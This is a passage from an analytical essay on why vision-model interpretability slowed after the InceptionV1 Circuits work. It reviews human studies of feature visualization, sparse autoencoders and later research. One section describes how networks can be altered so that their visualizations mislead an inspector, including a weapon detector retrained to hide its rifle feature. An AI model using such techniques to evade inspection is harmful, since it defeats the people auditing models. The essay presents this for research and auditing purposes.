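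One commenter accepted that working on several kinds of model was a reasonable way to spread bets, but objected to the word "crucial". The commenter argued that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain, so researchers first had to show that it could work at all. The world may eventually need fusion plants in many countries, the commenter wrote by way of comparison, but nobody has to study construction in each country before one plant works. In the commenter's view, researchers should check that images pose no special obstacle and otherwise concentrate on proving the method in one domain.

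A supporter of the project replied that its purpose was to understand how models work. The supporter cited induction heads as a success, saying they explained how language models learn from examples in a prompt. The critic doubted that they fully explained this. Another participant thought they were a large part of the explanation but was still confused about the rest. The critic also set a stricter test: a useful method should beat existing ones at some specific task, even if only in an artificial setting.

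Amodei's essay describes an experiment that comes closer to this test. One team at Anthropic deliberately gave a language model a flaw, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made productive use of interpretability tools. This is practical evidence of a kind the critic had asked for, but Amodei does not report that those teams did better than the ones without the tools. The experiment also gives some support to the strategy of proving the method on language models first.

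The best argument for studying image models came from a commenter who thought the lessons might transfer. An image generator can be far smaller than a comparably impressive language model. Stable Diffusion, a well-known generator, is tiny compared with language models, and the part of it that compresses and restores images is smaller still. Researchers could therefore study a system that people use instead of a two-layer toy model.

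Some image models also have a known right answer. An autoencoder, for instance, should return the picture it received, so a researcher can measure every error exactly. With a language model, nobody knows the ideal probability for each possible next word. If removing part of the model makes "Paris" 3% more likely, a researcher can usually judge only whether the change seems sensible.

The commenter also had a hunch that images might force researchers to deal with unfamiliar features. People already have names for the things that language describes, and they may look inside a language model only for things they can name. Images have plenty of structure that people recognise but cannot name. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, which nobody on Olah's team had expected, are a good example of an unfamiliar feature. But the commenter mainly had image generators and autoencoders in mind,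 and noted that a classifier's features may be familiar because people chose its labels. The argument therefore supports studying newer image models, and gives little reason to go back to InceptionV1.

Whether the lessons would transfer depends partly on how similar the models are. Joseph and Nanda answer "yes and no". Vision transformers have almost the same design as language models, so many techniques work on both. But a language model processes text in one direction, while the usual vision transformer lets every patch of an image attend to every other, which makes it harder to tell which way information is moving. Images also have no standard dictionary. A language model has a fixed list of perhaps 50,000 tokens, but a yellow patch on a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch" or "bird". A method that works on text may therefore need substantial changes before it works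 on images, which weakens the comparison with fusion plants.

The critic was right that interpretability had little practical success to show in 2024, but that does not show that studying language models was the best way to achieve it. They were the most important models to understand, but also among the hardest. The argument for studying smaller image models is sound, but its supporters had not yet used a lesson from them to solve a problem in language models. In a later post, *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, Joseph was still "pretty bearish" on putting language models ahead of everything else, and attributed the same outlook to Meta's research laboratory.

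Work on language models has since led unexpectedly back to pictures. *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Willison, 2025) quotes an Anthropic study of how a language model handles drawings made of text. A feature that fires for the eyes in a face built from keyboard characters also fires for eyes in SVG, a code for describing images, and for mentions of eyes in prose in several languages.

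## Did the methods themselves reach a limit?

Research on image models may also have slowed because its main method was weaker than it looked. Lucid's pictures were vivid, but a picture can look meaningful without helping anyone understand much about the neuron it came from. In 2020 researchers began to measure how informative the pictures were, and several of the results were poor. Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and the last Circuits article came out in April 2021, so a weakness that nobody found until 2023 can't have driven the group away, though it could have put off newcomers.

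### Generated pictures against photographs

The first direct test appeared in October 2020, while the Circuits thread was still running. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people to predict the behaviour of neurons in InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that make a neuron fire most strongly and nine that make it fire least, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. The reference images were either feature visualizations or ImageNet photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline.

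The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with the generated pictures and 92% of the time with the photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and people who saw no reference images did little better. So the generated pictures clearly helped, but people made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with photographs. They were also less confident with the generated pictures and took 3.7 seconds longer on average to answer correctly.

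A second experiment, with 23 people, ruled out some simple explanations for the generated pictures' lower score. Participants who knew about neural networks did no better than those who did not. With only one reference image instead of 18, participants scored 73% with photographs and about 65% with generated pictures. With all 18, they scored 91% and 72%. That 72% was ten points lower than the score for generated pictures in the first experiment, which suggests that the exact size of the gap isn't reliable, although photographs did better every time.

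Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between randomly chosen neurons and hand-picked ones, most of which came from the 2017 article on feature visualization. This was one result favourable to Olah's group, because critics had suspected that published feature visualizations came from unusually clear neurons.

The test did favour photographs in one way, because the reference images and the images to be judged were both photographs that drew extreme responses from the neuron. A participant who mistakes a car detector for a road detector, because the photographs of cars also show roads, will still choose the right photograph. Generated pictures should prevent that mistake, but avoiding it did not improve a participant's score. Borowski and colleagues replied that an explanation is meant to show how a neuron behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether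 generated pictures are better at showing what causes the neuron to respond.

### A test of cause

Reviewers and audiences raised the same question, which led to a second study. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (June 2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues reasoned that a person who knows what causes a neuron to fire should be able to predict the effect of hiding part of an image. They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it left the neuron's response lowest in one copy and highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the neuron more.

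In the study, 323 crowd workers completed more than 12,000 trials on neurons from nine layers of InceptionV1. Different groups saw generated pictures, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred except for the most important patch, or nothing.

| Experiment | No reference images | Generated pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two photographs, first experiment | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
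| Choosing between two photographs, second experiment | not reported here | 72% | 91% |
| Choosing between two covered copies | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

On the task that should have suited them best, the generated pictures were seven points better than no pictures, but no better than photographs. The mixture and the blurred photographs gave about the same result. A simple rule that ignores the neuron, such as always choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible, was right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

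The task was hard, which limits the conclusion. The square had a fixed size and often could not cover exactly the part that mattered. People did better when the two copies differed more in how strongly they activated the neuron. With margins of error of three to five points, the study could also have missed a small advantage for one kind of image. But it did not support the belief that generated pictures are especially good at showing causes.

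### Newer and larger models

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and better networks might have clearer neurons. A larger network has more neurons to spare, so it could need less superposition. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They compared nine models, from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images from the web. As in the earlier task, participants chose between two photographs. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 neurons, and 76,000 passed the quality checks.

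None of the models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. With photographs as reference images, scores were around 80% for all of them, and most differences were not statistically significant. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse than the oldest. The researchers chose a sample size that could detect a difference of ten percentage points, so they may have missed smaller ones.

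Generated pictures were again less helpful than photographs for every model on which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tried both. The generated pictures were generally least helpful for the most accurate classifiers. The recipe for making them may partly explain this, because its developers had tuned it for InceptionV1. The researchers adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the term that rewards varied images for each neuron, but could not revisit every choice. They left vision transformers out of this part of the study because they found no generation method they trusted.

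The most damaging result came from a small change to the task. Originally, the photograph people had to identify was among those in all of ImageNet that activate the neuron most strongly. For two of the networks, both versions of ResNet-50, the researchers replaced it with one from around the 99th percentile of the neuron's responses, still very high. Scores with photographs dropped sharply, and scores with generated pictures fell almost to chance. The neurons that people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder one.

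Researchers who study a neuron want to know what it does in general, and its strongest responses are a tiny part of that. The work on curve detectors had dealt with this by sorting photographs from the neuron's whole range of responses, which a Microscope page did not do. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that repeating even the easy test for all of InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 human responses and cost about $25,000, so they released their data in the hope that someone would build an automatic substitute.

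### Networks built to mislead

All these experiments measured how much people learn from honest pictures. In June 2023 Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the pictures can also be completely wrong. They altered InceptionV1 so that a neuron that responds to feathers in photographs would produce a picture of something else, such as a doughnut. In outline, the altered neuron computes:

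A = max(0, D − k · E) + max(0, F − k · (1 − E))

F is the original feather neuron, D is a doughnut neuron and k is a very large number. E is the output of a small added classifier, which gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image that gradient ascent is producing. When the input is a photograph, the first term is zero and A copies the feather neuron. During feature visualization, the second term is zero, so A copies the doughnut neuron and the program draws a doughnut. The classifier can easily tell the two kinds of image apart, because feature visualization begins with noise and never passes through anything that looks like a photograph. It was right 99.5% of the time.

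The researchers applied the trick to every neuron in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A variation made the pictures show the Mona Lisa. In ResNet-50, they used a different method, adding parts that stay inactive for photographs and respond only to the much stronger activations that feature visualization produces. All 512 neurons in one layer then had nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy.

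An inspector might notice such additions by examining the network's structure. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) avoided them by retraining the existing weights. Their main example was a weapon detector that wrongly treated assault rifles as harmless. After the manipulation, the picture for its assault-rifle feature resembled a penguin. The detector still recognised 98.0% of other weapons, down from 99.3%.

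The photographs revealed the manipulation, because the hundred that most strongly activated the feature were largely the same before and after, and none showed that species of penguin. Bareeva and colleagues therefore recommend checking dataset examples, although other researchers have found ways to manipulate those too. These attacks are a serious problem for a regulator inspecting a company's model, but they matter less for the history of the Circuits thread because nobody had tampered with InceptionV1.

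Geirhos and colleagues also tested the unaltered network. They generated images for its output classes, fed them back in and compared the activations in each layer with those from photographs. On their scale, 1 means that a generated image is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to each other, and 0 means that it is no more similar than photographs of a different class. The score was around 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The network therefore processes a generated image of a cat mostly differently from a photograph of a cat, even though both activate the cat output.

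Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how the network processes photographs. Their evidence is narrower than this conclusion, because they tested only visualizations of whole classes, made from the last layer. A visualization of a curve neuron in mixed3b passes through far fewer layers, so there are fewer places where the network could process it differently from a photograph. But the result is worrying for neurons near the output, where the Circuits group also had the least other evidence.

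### What a maximum leaves open

Better pictures might not solve the problem, because even a perfect one shows only the input at which a neuron's output is highest. One neuron might fire for every feather and another only for one particular drawing of a feather. If that drawing produced the highest output in both, their pictures would be the same.

Geirhos and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Let f(x) be the neuron's output for image x, with lowest value f_min and highest value f_max. Someone who always guesses the midpoint can never be wrong by more than half the range:

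|f(x) − guess| ≤ (f_max − f_min) / 2

Suppose that person is also given the images at both extremes and the two values, and can use any rule to predict f(x) elsewhere. For every neuron f, there is another neuron f′ with exactly the same extremes for which the rule's largest error is at least half the range, so the extra information guarantees no improvement. A second theorem shows that it does not even guarantee that the person can tell whether f(x) is nearer the top or the bottom. These results hold for neural networks, including trained ones. Guarantees are possible only under very strong assumptions, for example that f is a straight-line function of a single number.

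The theorem is a worst-case result. For any given rule, some neuron would defeat it, but that doesn't mean most neurons in a real network would, and the participants who scored 82% were evidently learning something from the pictures. The theorem does rule out treating a picture as proof of what a neuron does, and the same reasoning applies to a short page of top photographs, which also show only extremes.

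### How far the Circuits articles relied on pictures

Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to use feature visualization to find ideas, not to confirm them, and to combine it with other evidence. Olah's group had never claimed that pictures were enough, and Geirhos and colleagues quote the 2017 article's warning that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

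In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that curve detectors detect curves. Only one depends on feature visualization, while three use photographs or drawn images and three use the weights. The case for the curve detectors would still be good without feature visualization.

The case for most other neurons is weaker, because few of them got more than a quick look. Olah and colleagues, discussing the dog-head detector, call a feature visualization together with dataset examples "already quite a strong argument". The mixed condition in the 2021 experiment tested roughly this combination, with five photographs and four generated pictures. People did no better with it than with either kind alone. Crowd workers who spend a few seconds on each neuron are not a fair substitute for researchers who spend hours, but Olah's group also labelled much of its catalogue after only a quick look.

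Mistaken labels would then lead to mistaken descriptions of circuits. To interpret the weights from the wheel neuron to the car neuron, researchers must already know that the first one detects wheels. They can check such labels in early layers by following the weights back to the pixels, but this is much harder in later layers.

The picture of the cat-and-car neuron may have misled its makers. If Cammarata is right about the shared V shape, the group had used a picture for confirmation, which Geirhos and colleagues warn against.

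### A repair for deeper networks

Fel and colleagues tried to improve the pictures with MACO, a method that fixes the strength of each wave. They used MACO and Lucid's recipe to make class pictures from a vision transformer, then gave the pictures to six other classifiers. These classifiers chose the intended class for 48% to 84% of MACO's pictures and 25% to 62% of those made with Lucid's recipe.

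Fel and colleagues also ran a version of the covered-square test, because a recognisable picture is not necessarily a good explanation. They analysed answers from 174 people, who saw MACO's pictures, Lucid-style pictures or none. Each person judged 19 classes for each of three networks. Compared with no pictures, MACO's pictures multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.0 with a mask that hides unimportant areas and by 2.5 without it. Lucid-style pictures gave no statistically significant improvement. The vision transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict.

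This is good evidence that some of the weakness lay in Lucid's specific method and not in the whole idea of generating pictures. But the experiment had no group that saw photographs, so it doesn't show that MACO would have beaten photographs, the baseline that outperformed the older method. It also covered only output classes, such as "peacock" or "hot dog", whose meanings are already known, and not the neurons between input and output, which are the ones that need explaining.

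### Returning to InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders

The obstacle that worried the Circuits group most was polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues called them "a major challenge for the circuits agenda" in March 2020. Better pictures would not have removed this obstacle, because even a perfect picture of such a neuron would show several unrelated things. The group hoped that someone could "unfold" a network so that every feature had its own neuron, or train a network that never mixed features.

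In June 2024, Liv Gorton did something close to unfolding in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers that the Circuits group had catalogued. Let x be the list of neuron outputs at one position in an image. The autoencoder rewrites it as:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Each d_i is a dictionary entry, which is a fixed direction in the space of neurons. The number f_i(x) is how active that entry is, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the following total small:

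|x − b − Σ f_i(x) d_i|² + λ Σ f_i(x) |d_i|

The first part is the error in reproducing x, and the second is the penalty for using entries, which grows with λ.

The autoencoder can separate features that share a neuron because it uses the outputs of many neurons together. For example, neuron 359 in mixed3b fires for curves at two very different angles, so its output alone is not enough to tell which curve is present. But the two curves also excite different sets of other neurons, so the autoencoder can assign a separate entry to each curve.

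Gorton used about five billion activations, sampled from ten positions in each training photograph. The sampling favored strong activations because most positions show dull background. To save computing power, the autoencoder for mixed3b covered only the 96 neurons in the branch where the curve detectors cluster. Its dictionary had 768 entries, eight times the number of neurons.

Some entries matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at angles where the original family had gaps. Gorton checked this with the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used in 2020, so the results can be compared directly. A neuron in mixed3b that had seemed to detect boundaries with fur on one side similarly split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Another neuron, in the second layer, which the Circuits group had tried and failed to classify, split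 into detectors for changes in brightness at various angles, colour contrasts and complex line patterns.

Neuron 359 split into three entries instead of the expected two. Two responded to one curve each, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ rose, the double-curve entry grew weaker and the two single-curve entries grew stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the features a researcher finds depend partly on λ, which the researcher chooses.

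Gorton describes the work as a very early report and gives examples without counting how many neurons the method can explain. The method changed what researchers examine, but Gorton still interpreted the entries with the older techniques, feature visualization and photographs. The photographs came from ten levels of activation, not just the top, which avoids the worst problem with Microscope's pages. Gorton first had to correct Lucent's copy of InceptionV1, because small errors in one layer had significantly changed the network's behaviour.

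The paper does not test whether later layers use the newly found curve detectors, even though use by later layers was one of the seven arguments in *Zoom In*. This gap matters more because Cammarata raised the same kind of objection to the hidden car feature in 2026. Finding a direction that responds to a curve shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses that direction as a feature.

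Gorton also trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b instead of one branch, and found that many features were spread over several branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch with the curve detectors, so an autoencoder restricted to one branch will miss some features. Curve detectors were still among the most concentrated features, which agrees with the original finding on branches.

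Bozoukov continued this work in 2025 with a k-sparse autoencoder, a variant that limits the number of active entries directly instead of penalizing them. Bozoukov reported features spread over layers as well as branches, and concluded that much remained to be done to understand InceptionV1 as a whole. Suggested next steps included dashboards showing all the features at once, which would be a version of Microscope for dictionary entries.

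### What the group knew before it left

Researchers documented the main limits in this order:

| Limit | Date |
|---|---|
| Pictures alone are not enough | 2017 |
| Polysemantic neurons are a major challenge for circuits | March 2020 |
| Photographs help people more than generated pictures | October 2020 |
| Feature visualization is unreliable on the largest CLIP models | March 2021 |
| Generated pictures have no advantage in a test of cause | June 2021 |
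| Pictures can mislead, and newer models are no easier to interpret | June and July 2023 |

The first three came before Olah left. Olah probably knew about the October 2020 experiment, since Borowski and colleagues thank Olah for answering questions on *Distill*'s chat channel. But the result gave little reason to abandon image models. It showed that photographs were the better guide, and Microscope already displayed them beside its generated pictures. The Circuits group could have relied on them more and continued its work.

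Polysemantic neurons were a better reason to stop, because in 2020 nobody had a practical way to separate their meanings. But language models had the same problem in a worse form, so it cannot explain why the researchers preferred them. It may have made image models easier to leave, since the researchers had to solve superposition next in either kind of model, and they considered language models more important.

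## How far did vision interpretability really stall?

How far vision interpretability stalled depends on how broadly it is defined. The project of explaining InceptionV1 neuron by neuron stopped in April 2021, and nobody has completed it. Broader research on the internal features and circuits of image models slowed for about two and a half years, picked up from late 2023, and is still much smaller than the same work on language models. The wider field of explaining image models by any method shows no sign of having stalled.

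### InceptionV1 after the Circuits thread

Since the last Circuits article, only a handful of people have tried to explain more of InceptionV1. Zimmermann, Geirhos and their colleagues kept using the network until 2023, but they were testing feature visualizations. Gorton's study of the missing curve detectors appeared in June 2024, more than three years after the Circuits thread ended. Gorton also published a preliminary look at mixed5b, one of the network's last layers, that year. Bozoukov, who cites both, suggested in 2025 that computers should label the features.

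Two years after Gorton's study, a team at Goodfire returned to the curve detectors. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used them to test a new method because the answer was already known. The team included Cammarata, who had studied the original ten neurons.

A sparse autoencoder records only how strongly each feature is present, so it needs separate dictionary entries for curves at different angles. Fel and colleagues instead grouped the directions into blocks:

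x ≈ Σ_g (z_g1 d_g1 + z_g2 d_g2 + … + z_gb d_gb)

Here x is the list of neuron outputs, and block g is the b directions d_g1 to d_gb. The overall size of a block's coefficients z shows how strongly the feature is present, and their proportions show which version. Only a few blocks can be active at once.

A single block responded to curves at every angle, whereas each original neuron, and each of Gorton's entries, covers a narrow range. The researchers gave the block 16 directions and measured how its output changed as they turned a drawn curve through a full circle. Most of the change came from three parts, each of which repeats a different number of times:

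| Repeats in a full turn | Share of the variation | Smallest turn that leaves this part unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 59% | 360° |
| Twice | 18% | 180° |
| Three times | 12% | 120° |

Fel and colleagues think some early curve detectors also respond to a curve turned by 180 degrees because they detect the part that repeats twice in a full rotation.

If the researchers are right, the ten curve detectors and the "missing" ones are samples from one continuous feature. On artificial data with known features, their method also recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each feature, compared with 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. But the researchers built that data on the same assumption as their method, so the test favoured it. A compact description of the curve neurons also doesn't prove that later layers use the angle in this form.

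Researchers now use InceptionV1 to test new methods on a problem with a known answer. This is useful, but it differs from the original plan to go through all 10,000 neurons.

### What the publication counts show

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, counted papers in Web of Science, an index of academic publications:

| Search phrase | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
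| "explainable artificial intelligence" | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 |
| "mechanistic interpretability" | 3 | 9 | 23 |

Explainable AI is the broad field of methods for explaining a model's decisions, such as heat maps that mark the important parts of a photograph. It roughly doubled in two years, while mechanistic interpretability grew faster, but from almost nothing. Neither row separates image models from language models, and no published yearly count appears to.

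The second row also greatly undercounts the research. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out that much of the field's work appears on blogs and forums, which the index does not cover, and that some researchers do the work without using the name. Their list of milestones is a better guide to where attention went. It has eleven entries from 2020 to 2023. The first is the introduction of circuits in InceptionV1. None of the other ten names an image model, and most concern language models or small artificial networks. The contrast is large, but the list shows only what the two reviewers thought important, so it can't prove that little work on image models took place.

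Researchers across AI turned to language models, not only those working on interpretability. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analysed 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword, under 4% of the total. In 2025, 3,720 did, or about 19%. Large language models were among the ten most common topics over the whole period even at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference that had published no papers on them before 2020. Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, before most of this growth.

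Computer vision research grew, with CVPR publishing 1,655 main-track papers in 2021 and 2,862 in 2025. But vision researchers had newer models to study, and networks that could only sort photographs into fixed categories were becoming an old subject for them too. Across the five conferences, papers on diffusion models, the usual design for image generators, rose from about 128 in 2022 to about 2,101 in 2025.

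### Neurons labelled by computer

University researchers had studied the neurons of image models before the Circuits thread began, and continued after it ended. One of their main aims was to label neurons automatically. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, pioneered this approach, according to *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025). It uses photographs in which people have already outlined objects, materials and other things. For each neuron and each concept, the program compares the area M where the neuron fires strongly with the area L that people have labelled:

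overlap = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The numerator is the area M and L share, and the denominator is the total area they cover together. A neuron that fired on exactly the pixels labelled "car" would score 1 for that concept. The program gives the neuron the highest-scoring label, but it can choose only from concepts that somebody has outlined in the images.

In 2022, CLIP-Dissect removed the need for outlines by using CLIP, which matches pictures with text, to find the words that best fit a neuron's responses. MAIA, from 2024, goes further and has an AI model investigate the neuron. The model can look at dataset examples, generate or edit images, measure the neuron's response and then revise its guess.

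These methods address a serious practical problem with the Circuits work, where studying ten neurons took months. They help less with the scientific problem, because a researcher still has to work out how the weights combine the labelled neurons.

Concept relevance propagation, from 2023, comes closer to this. It traces the score for a single prediction back through the network to show which neurons contributed and which parts of the image they responded to. Because it explains individual decisions, it belongs partly to the older tradition of heat maps. Three of its developers, Dreyer, Samek and Lapuschkin, were still publishing on image models in June 2026.

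### Taking CLIP's description of an image apart

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt developed one of the clearest methods from outside the original group. They used a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, v, and a text into another list, t. The image and text match well when v · t is high. Their method aims to identify which parts of the network produced v.

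As in a language model, the attention heads and MLP layers add their results to a running total, so v is a sum, apart from some rescaling:

v = v₀ + Σ a_lh + Σ m_l

Here a_lh is what head h in layer l added, m_l is what the MLP layer added, and v₀ is what was there at the start. The match with a text is a sum as well:

v · t = v₀ · t + Σ a_lh · t + Σ m_l · t

A researcher can use this to calculate how much each head contributed to the match between a photograph and the words "a red car". The calculation doesn't require gradient ascent or generated pictures.

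It does not yet show what a head does in general. For that, the researchers wrote an algorithm called TextSpan, which works as follows:

1. Run many images through CLIP and record what one head adds for each of them.
2. Take a prepared list of text descriptions, and find the one whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's outputs.
3. Remove that part of the variation and look for the description that accounts for most of the rest.
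4. Repeat this several times, then read the chosen descriptions.

If the descriptions chosen for an attention head are nearly all colours, the head probably deals with colour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, a 2025 review in ICLR Blogposts, reports that Gandelsman and colleagues found heads for colour and for counting. They also found that the last few layers have the largest direct effect on accuracy, and that removing the direct contribution of attention in early layers has little effect. Balasubramanian and colleagues later confirmed that the final four layers are important in a wider range of vision transformers.

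The sum counts only what a head adds directly to v. An early head may add little and still matter a great deal, because later heads use its output. The method is therefore good at showing where the network produces its final description of an image, but weaker at showing how the network computed it. The Circuits articles had the opposite strength, because they started at the pixels and made little progress in the later layers.

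Researchers could also use TextSpan to reduce a model's reliance on misleading cues and to search for images that share one property, such as colour. For example, if a classifier recognises water birds partly by the water behind them, removing the heads that respond to the background could make it rely on the bird instead.

TextSpan can choose only from descriptions on its list. The 2025 *Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* adds that such explanations have mostly covered simple concepts, such as colour and location, and may not work for abstract ones such as physical laws.

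### A workshop of their own

In June 2025, CVPR held a workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision. Its organisers, led by Tamar Rott Shaham of MIT, gave their reasons for it in a funding application on Manifund, *the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision*. They knew of no earlier workshop on the subject at a computer-vision conference. They wrote that interpretability workshops at general machine-learning conferences were very popular but mostly about language models, and that fewer people worked on vision. They thought this was because language research has long had close links with safety, and because companies deal with safety problems when producing large language models.

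The applicants had a reason to stress a gap because they were asking for money, but the list of milestones also suggests one. The application is also good evidence of who led the revival. The organisers included Rott Shaham, who had led the work on MAIA, and Gandelsman. Bau and Antonio Torralba, who had worked on Network Dissection, agreed to speak, as did Sonia Joseph, the main developer of Prisma. The academic groups that had carried on with vision models were now adopting the name "mechanistic interpretability". Nanda contributed some money for extras such as dinners, and wrote that the workshop would take place even without it.

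CVF's proceedings, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025), contain eleven papers. Judging by their titles, three concern convolutional networks: Bozoukov's on InceptionV1, one on how ResNet18 recognises things at different sizes, and one on separating the meanings of polysemantic neurons. Others deal with vision transformers, CLIP, image generators and the human visual cortex.

A second edition followed in June 2026 under a new name. According to CVPR's *How Do Vision Models Work*, the organisers widened the subject from mechanisms to the scientific study of how vision models learn, represent and reason. CVF's *How Do Vision Models Work?* (2026) again lists eleven papers. Four titles mention vision transformers, one mentions convolutional networks and none mentions InceptionV1. The workshop has survived, but a broader subject did not bring more papers into the proceedings. (Proceedings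 are an incomplete measure, because workshops also include talks and other contributions.)

For comparison, a general workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2025 drew more than 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. The two workshops can't be compared exactly, because one figure counts attendees and the other counts published papers.

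### New dictionaries and circuits

Sparse autoencoders gave researchers a common method for vision and language models. Several groups have trained them on CLIP since 2024, including Rao and colleagues (2024), Joseph and colleagues (2025) and Ro and colleagues (2026), according to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026).

In the study that included the curve block, Fel and colleagues also examined DINOv3, a large vision model trained on images without labels. Each block could use up to 16 dimensions but used between two and four on average. This suggests that a typical visual concept in DINOv3 varies internally, as a curve varies in angle, and that a dictionary of single directions splits it up. One block responded to lighting. Its strength followed the brightness of the scene as the researchers moved an artificial sun around twelve computer-made objects. They inspected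 another block with MACO, the improved version of Lucid's recipe, and the generated pictures changed smoothly from cabbage leaves to cauliflower.

Other researchers have traced whole circuits, though mostly in models that combine images with language. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studies Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model that answers questions about pictures. Its image encoder divides a picture into 4,096 patches and condenses them into 256 tokens. A 34-layer language model then processes these tokens together with the words of the question.

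Yang and colleagues replaced each MLP layer of the language model with a transcoder, a sparse network that learns to imitate what the layer does. A transcoder's features are easier to read than the layer's neurons. They then calculated how much each feature s contributed to a later feature t:

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is how active the first feature is, and w is the strength of its connection to the second. The arithmetic is the same as in the car neuron, except that w applies to only one picture and question, because the attention patterns change with the input.

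Features that combined the look of a thing with its meaning appeared only from about layer 20. Most earlier features dealt with either images or words. To test one circuit, the researchers gave the model a picture of Mars, suppressed the visual features for Mars and switched on those for Earth. The model's answer changed to match Earth. They also looked at why the model gives five as the number of fingers on a six-fingered hand. The model has circuits that can count things in pictures, but the general features for "hand" were so strong that they activated the circuit for "five", while the features for "6" were suppressed.

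The Mars experiment is good evidence that those features affect the answer, which a stored picture on Microscope could not show. But the study covers one model, and people had to group the features by hand, so Yang and colleagues could not easily measure how accurate their circuits were. The work also took a lot of computing time. Training the transcoders took about 60 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, and collecting examples to interpret roughly 1,000 features in one graph took another 20.

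The study also leaves out the image encoder, the part of the model that resembles InceptionV1. It traces what the language model does with 256 image tokens, but not how the encoder produced them. Some of the revival is therefore research on how language models use images, and it tells us little about how a network detects a wheel from pixels.

Even so, the result weakens a recent objection. In June 2025, *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* argued that models combining several kinds of input have nothing equivalent to circuits, because the influence of one kind on another is spread through the network. Eight months later, Yang and colleagues had isolated such an influence and used it to change the model's answer. The objection may still hold in the part of the model where separate networks process each kind of input, because they did not trace that part.

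Researchers have also begun to study models that control robots. Grant and colleagues examined five such models and found that averaging activations over all the tokens destroys information needed to choose an action, even when a dictionary can reproduce the averaged activations accurately. Accurate reconstruction, the usual measure of a sparse autoencoder, therefore doesn't guarantee that a method has kept the information the robot needs to act.

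### Why reviews still find a gap

Most reviewers agree that interpretability research is well ahead on language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, by Bereska and Gavves (2024), called for the field to expand into vision. The 2025 survey of multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, found that "a substantial gap remains" between them and language models. According to the survey, many methods could transfer with moderate changes but had not been used much. For example, researchers had often traced how language models store facts, but had rarely done so for multimodal models. Methods for correcting false statements and editing what a model knows were also less developed for multimodal models. Researchers also faced the new difficulty of putting the contents of an image token into words.

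Reviews go out of date quickly, and their conclusions depend on how they define their terms. The ICLR Blogposts review said in 2025 that nobody had yet applied sparse autoencoders to vision-language models. The survey from the same year cites three projects that had applied them to CLIP, which it counts as a vision-language model. Both statements may be reasonable if the ICLR review meant only models that write text.

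A review's scope can also hide research on convolutional networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) concentrates on work from 2025 and 2026 and on transformers, including vision transformers and robot-control models. It covers other architectures only where they are relevant to the methods. Readers of such a review would learn little about InceptionV1 even if research on that model were thriving.

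*Modelpedia* (2026), which catalogues research findings about particular models, gives a slightly different picture. It draws mainly on papers from ICLR 2025, a general machine-learning conference. Language models and vision-language models were by far the most studied, so the gap is widest for models that handle only images, the kind studied in the Circuits thread.

### Two communities, two impressions

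Each of these measures covers a different group of researchers:

| Measure | Whom it covers | What it misses |
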